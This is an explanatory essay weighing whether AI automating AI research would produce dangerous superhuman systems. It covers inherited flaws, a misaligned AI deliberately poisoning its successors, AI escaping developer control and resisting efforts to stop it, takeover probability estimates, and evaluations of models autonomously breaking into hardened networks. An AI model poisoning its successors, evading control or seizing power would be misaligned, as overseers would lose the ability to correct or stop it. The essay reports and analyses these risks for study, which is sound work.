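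Flaws can also spread from one generation of AI systems to the next. AI systems already write code for their successors and judge how those successors behave in training. If a system rewards the wrong behavior, its successor may learn the same fault and pass it on when judging the generation after that. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could also deliberately "poison" its successors' development.

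Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a hidden flaw that passes to all later ones. After twenty generations, the chance that the latest system has such a flaw is 64%. If reviewers catch nine out of ten of these flaws, the chance falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a later generation repairs an inherited flaw. But it shows why a company might be able to develop twenty generations safely over twenty years but not over two, when reviewers would catch fewer of the flaws.

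Chan and colleagues think that, at worst, AI systems could keep running outside their developers' control and form networks that are hard to contain. They consider human extinction possible in the extreme case. This outcome requires all three premises. A rapid take-off mainly makes the third premise, that correction fails, more likely.

### A society that cannot keep up

Chan and colleagues see loss of control as one of three dangers in an intelligence explosion. Another is that new threats could arrive faster than society can adapt, even if AI does exactly what its users ask. Many of these threats would probably arise anyway, but with more time people could prepare for them or agree not to develop certain technologies.

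Defense is hardest where AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up defenses. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Designing both ten times faster would therefore help the attacker more. AI that can help make a biological weapon might also appear before anyone has developed adequate safeguards against misuse.

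### Power without checks

The third danger is that an intelligence explosion would give a few people too much power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful group only if it can't vastly outthink and outmaneuver them. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could also use them to persuade key officials.

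Automation would also remove a check on people who want to seize power. Today they need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI did their work, a would-be ruler would need far fewer people to agree.

Perfectly obedient AI would make this danger worse, so solving goal alignment is not enough to make superhuman AI safe. The danger depends on one group having a large lead. Chan and colleagues point out that the spread of AI technology could help preserve existing checks, and the leading companies are currently close together. But a fast take-off would make even a short lead more valuable.

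### How institutions could limit the danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They accuse many AI executives of ignoring such limits, and think some of the industry's harshest critics make the same mistake when they treat slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe.

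They also doubt that AI research is close to full automation. In their first tests of open-ended research by AI agents, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers the agents wrote. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, since a change in the results would be an early warning.

The argument about institutions is convincing for most of AI's benefits, because a hospital has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and win patients' trust before it can use a new system. It is less convincing for harms, because neither a criminal nor an AI system outside human control would wait for approval. Physical limits still apply to attackers, who would need materials and equipment to make a weapon. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology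 much, because experiments and supply chains take time. But many harms, including most cyberattacks, require little more than computers.

Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they favor a range of defenses, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For instance, hospitals that can operate without their computer systems would suffer less from an attack, whether a person or an AI system carried it out. Resilience therefore addresses the third premise without first solving alignment.

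### Whether safety research can keep pace

Automated researchers could work on safety as well as on making AI more capable. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on the safety problem of supervising stronger models. Pachocki adds that safety has often advanced along with AI in general. For example, reading a model's chain of thought became possible only after developers built reasoning models.

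AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check, which puts safety research at a disadvantage relative to capabilities research. Developers can quickly measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but nobody has a satisfactory test of whether a model would behave well in a situation it has never encountered. Suppose AI made capabilities research ten times faster and safety research only four times faster. After a year, safety researchers would have done four years of work at the old pace, but they would have needed to do ten to keep up with capabilities. A company could compensate by giving safety a larger share of its automated researchers and chips, but this would weaken its competitive position.

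### AI-assisted defense

Cybersecurity is the best current test of whether defenders can keep up with attackers, because both sides can use AI and much of the work is digital. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study of work led by its cyber defense center, describes trying out frontier models to protect the government itself.

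Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon began with the maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker can test an AI agent on someone else's network and accept that it will sometimes break things. Fixing a flaw in a program doesn't protect an organization that never installs the update, and a company that lets an agent change its own network has to worry about what else the agent might break.

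In September and early November 2026, officials had seen many more fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. But by 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. These reports cover one country over a few months, so they can't settle whether AI will favor attackers or defenders in the long run.

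### Danger below the superhuman level

None of the weaknesses used in those attacks was new, and the NCSC said that the agents' tools gave attackers no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. AI can therefore do serious harm without surpassing human experts at anything, if it lets people do familiar harmful things far more often.

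The most capable models can also break into networks with much better protection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) described a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. In April, the best result had been Claude Mythos Preview's success against a small, weakly defended network. The table gives the new results, as reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

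| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate under these conditions were much below 80%. The two successful models came out less than three months apart, and over that time the median cost fell by more than half. AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgment that both models have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability.

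Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three caveats, all of which favored the models: AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. The missing security team probably matters most for judging the danger to a well-run company, since people could notice and respond to an intruder during a fifteen-hour attack. The safeguards affect what the public can do with these models now, but they would offer no protection against someone who stole the model or a developer who released an equally capable one without them.

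GPT-6 Astra is far from superhuman at most intellectual work, yet it broke into a hardened network in every run it finished. Pachocki argues that AI doesn't have to surpass people at everything to be very dangerous, only at enough things. Skill at breaking into computers is especially important because it could give a system without a body or a bank account the means to act, through access to other people's machines and money.

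These results weaken the inference as a guide to when danger begins. In the inference, human-level AI leads to superhuman AI, which brings the danger, but AI is already doing harm even though it does not yet match experts across most intellectual work. Ruling out an intelligence explosion would therefore not show that AI is safe, and computer security needs to improve before AI reaches general superhuman ability.

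A hacked company can usually restore its systems, but people who infer that human-level AI would lead to dangerous AI are mostly worried about harm that nobody could undo. For people to lose control of AI permanently, the AI would have to stay ahead of everyone trying to stop it, which takes much more than skill at hacking. Superhuman AI might be able to do this, and a rapid take-off would make it easier. Whether it would try depends on its aims, or on the aims of whoever controlled it, and the evidence from current models isn't good enough for anyone to predict those aims with confidence.

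## How probable the whole chain is

Self-improvement leads from human-level AI to superhuman and dangerous AI only if all four links in the inference hold. The whole chain therefore can't be more probable than its least likely link, and it is usually a good deal less probable. We can estimate its probability by assuming that human-level AI exists and asking how likely each link is if the earlier ones have held.

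### Multiplying the links

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. "Soon" means within five years.

| Link | Probability if the earlier links hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do AI research | 90% | 90% |
| The feedback outruns what slows it | 60% | 54% |
| AI becomes superhuman across most intellectual work within five years | 75% | 40.5% |
| The resulting systems are dangerous | 40% | 16.2% |

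Three of the four links are more likely than not, but the probability of all four is only about 16%. This kind of calculation is easy to abuse. Anyone can split a claim into ten steps, give each a 90% chance and arrive at 35%. A low result means little unless each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

Suppose, for example, that improvements to AI software are equally likely to turn out plentiful or scarce. The second and third links each have a 90% chance of holding if improvements are plentiful, and a 30% chance if they are scarce. Each link is then 60% likely on its own. The chance that both hold is 45%, the average of 81% in the plentiful case and 9% in the scarce case, rather than the 36% that comes from multiplying 60% by 60%. If the second link holds, improvements are probably plentiful, which raises the probability of the third link from 60% to the 75% in the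 table. Using 60% there would give a total of 13% instead of 16%.

Other causes connect the links too. A shortage of chips would make both the second and third links less likely, and a faster take-off makes the fourth more likely. The connection can also be negative, since a visible acceleration might frighten governments into stopping it, which would make the third link less likely.

Other routes to superhuman AI raise the total again. In the example, the chain breaks at the first or second link 46% of the time. If more hardware and human research still produce superhuman AI within five years in a third of those cases, and a quarter of the resulting systems are dangerous because people have had longer to prepare, the total rises by about 4 percentage points to 20%. The chance of superhuman AI by any route, dangerous or not, is 56%, so someone with these numbers would expect it to follow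 soon but would give the inference's full conclusion only a 20% chance.

The answer also depends on how long "soon" is. The next table changes only the chance that superhuman AI arrives in time.

| "Soon" means within | Third link | Superhuman AI if the first or second link fails | Total probability of dangerous superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 2% | 7% |
| 5 years | 75% | 33% | 20% |
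| 20 years | 90% | 80% | 29% |

The last row is probably too high, because the table keeps the danger constant and a slower arrival would leave more time for safety work. Even so, two people who disagree only about the meaning of "soon" could give answers as far apart as 7% and 29%.

### What AI researchers have said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey on the subject. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the survey dates from October 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in leading AI venues, and each answered only some of the questions.

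For the questions about an intelligence explosion, respondents had to imagine that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. They read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument an "even chance (41-60%)" of being broadly correct.

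The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance within thirty. The typical respondent thought AI vastly better than people at all professions was unlikely within two years (a median of 10%) but probable within thirty (60%).

According to the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 299 people answered the question about the argument in 2023, and the medians had hardly changed since 2016. Respondents disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

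The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. The question had no deadline and covered every route to a bad outcome, so the 5% isn't an estimate of the fourth link alone.

Small changes in wording can greatly change answers like these. As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

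Estimates also depend on who is asked. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly modified version of one of the survey's extinction questions. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most.

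For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of those interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. These interviews are probably the source of Semafor's report that 23 of 25 experts thought an explosion possible.

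In sixteen of the interviews, however, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Academics were more skeptical than people at the leading AI companies, who said they discussed the subject regularly at work. Some participants thought academics were too far from the latest systems to judge, while skeptics pointed out that companies need to impress investors. The sample can't show which group is right or how common each view is, because ten of the 25 participants were found through personal connections and recommendations.

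### Forecasts with a deadline

METR (2025) ran a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute (training compute and better algorithms combined). This meant growing at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

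The gap almost disappeared when forecasters imagined AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, with medians of 20.5% and 18%. So the two groups seem to have disagreed partly about whether AI would become that capable before 2029.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the effects on society. The experts' medians were above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, because the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to keep the effects small. There were only 18 participants, so the exact medians deserve little weight.

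Past accuracy doesn't favor either group, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts in various fields did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both can also underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on another of the institute's panels predicted that the best AI would score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 had reached that score by the time the institute published the results.

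In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement, and a 30% chance for 2027. If this hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark thinks the delay will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which is compatible with his 20% estimate if he expects either an explosion in the next few years or, more probably, a much slower path. His views were a large change from an April 2025 episode in which, according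 to Metacast's episode listing, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he expected AGI no earlier than 2045 and didn't think an intelligence explosion was plausible.

Patel has also changed position. He was "moderately bearish" about the short term in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025), but now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main reason, given in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), is how quickly AI learned to solve well-defined problems in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem that it solved in 88 hours. Mathematicians also want new theories, which AI has rarely supplied. Patel argues that AI companies mostly need to know whether a method works, so the ability to solve well-defined problems should be even more useful to them.

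In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel later replied to a reader who used AI at work every day and had seen nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agreed that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The reader's experience and Patel's account could both be accurate, since AI may speed up AI research well before it transforms ordinary office work.

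The forecasts of November 2026 are not independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how Patel, the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano all revised their views after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Because all three were responding to the same report, treating the report and their new forecasts as separate support for an explosion would count the same evidence twice.

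### Why the numbers can't be compared directly

| Source | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI vastly better than people at all professions | Two years after machines can do every task better | 10% |
| METR | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018 to 2024 | Before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| Clark | AI can build its own successor without people | End of 2028 | 60% |
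| Erdil, in the debate with Kokotajlo | An explosion produces AI better than any expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |

Only the first estimate starts from the existence of human-level AI, as the inference does. Clark's estimate covers the first link and its date, but not whether progress would then accelerate. METR's question doesn't require AI to cause the acceleration, since a surge in spending on chips would also count. Erdil's estimate covers the first three links, but it also includes the chance that AI can automate research before 2029.

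To turn a dated forecast like Erdil's into a conditional one, we divide it by the chance that AI research is fully automated in time, assuming that an explosion requires full automation. If Erdil shared Clark's 60%, the result would be about 33%. If Erdil thought full automation only 25% likely by then, the same forecast would imply an 80% chance of an explosion if full automation happened in time. A low probability of an explosion before 2029 therefore doesn't show that someone rejects the inference.

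Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, has given separate estimates for AI being able to take over and for an actual takeover. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports his estimate of about 10% for an actual takeover. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives about a 30% chance that AI able to take over would do so within the year. This is rough, because the 10% may allow for a slowdown that the one in three excludes.

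Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a third figure, a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. This estimate has no one-year limit, so it doesn't contradict the 10%.

### What the absence of an explosion counts for

Companies have offered capable general assistants since about 2023, and their researchers have used AI heavily since 2025. Even at Anthropic, where progress may have doubled in speed, researchers have not yet come close to making years of advances in a few months. Whether this is evidence against the inference depends on what its proponents predicted.

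The lack of an intelligence explosion so far is strong evidence against the claim that any capable general assistant will quickly lead to one. Suppose someone in 2023 thought two theories equally likely. On the first, such assistants had a 90% chance of setting off an explosion within three years. On the second, an explosion would have to wait until AI research was fully automated. After three years without an explosion, the probability of the first theory falls from 50% to 9%. The lack of an explosion is weaker evidence against the idea that partial automation is enough, because AI has done a large share of the research for only about a year. It is consistent with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

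But the record has almost no bearing on what would follow full automation. People who think full automation would cause an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it both expected no explosion by now, so its absence doesn't favor either view. The years since 2023 also don't refute a version in which the explosion begins once AI matches experts across most intellectual work, because AI hasn't reached that level.

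Rapid progress in programming over the last few years is indirect evidence for the first link, and a faster pace at Anthropic is some indirect evidence for the second. Forecasts of ordinary AI progress, however, have done little to show which side is right. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later.

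### Whether new data could settle the question in advance

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts to discuss the automation of AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that the participants couldn't agree on whether progress would accelerate or level off, and that new data might not resolve the disagreement beforehand. They describe four ways in which automation could proceed:

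- **Explosion.** AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement helps to produce larger ones.
- **Fizzle.** AI also does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep progress accelerating.
- **Fixed bottleneck.** AI speeds up some tasks, but others that it can't do hold back the whole.
- **Expanding work.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps creating new tasks that only people can do.

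At first, an explosion and a fizzle could look the same, with AI taking over a growing share of the work. Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. If AI struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic sees a limit on its general intelligence, while a believer expects better software to fix the problem soon. If AI automates more tasks, the believer expects it to automate the rest faster, while the skeptic replies that the easy tasks came first.

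The events of November 2026 suggest that this is slightly too pessimistic, since METR's findings changed some people's minds. But Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagreed after those findings, mainly over how much progress better software could produce with a fixed supply of chips. Some measurements could reduce that disagreement. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, and whether AI needs less data to learn unfamiliar tasks. The hardest parts of research, such as setting its direction, may produce little data until shortly before AI can do them, so the clearest evidence might come too late to be much use as a warning.
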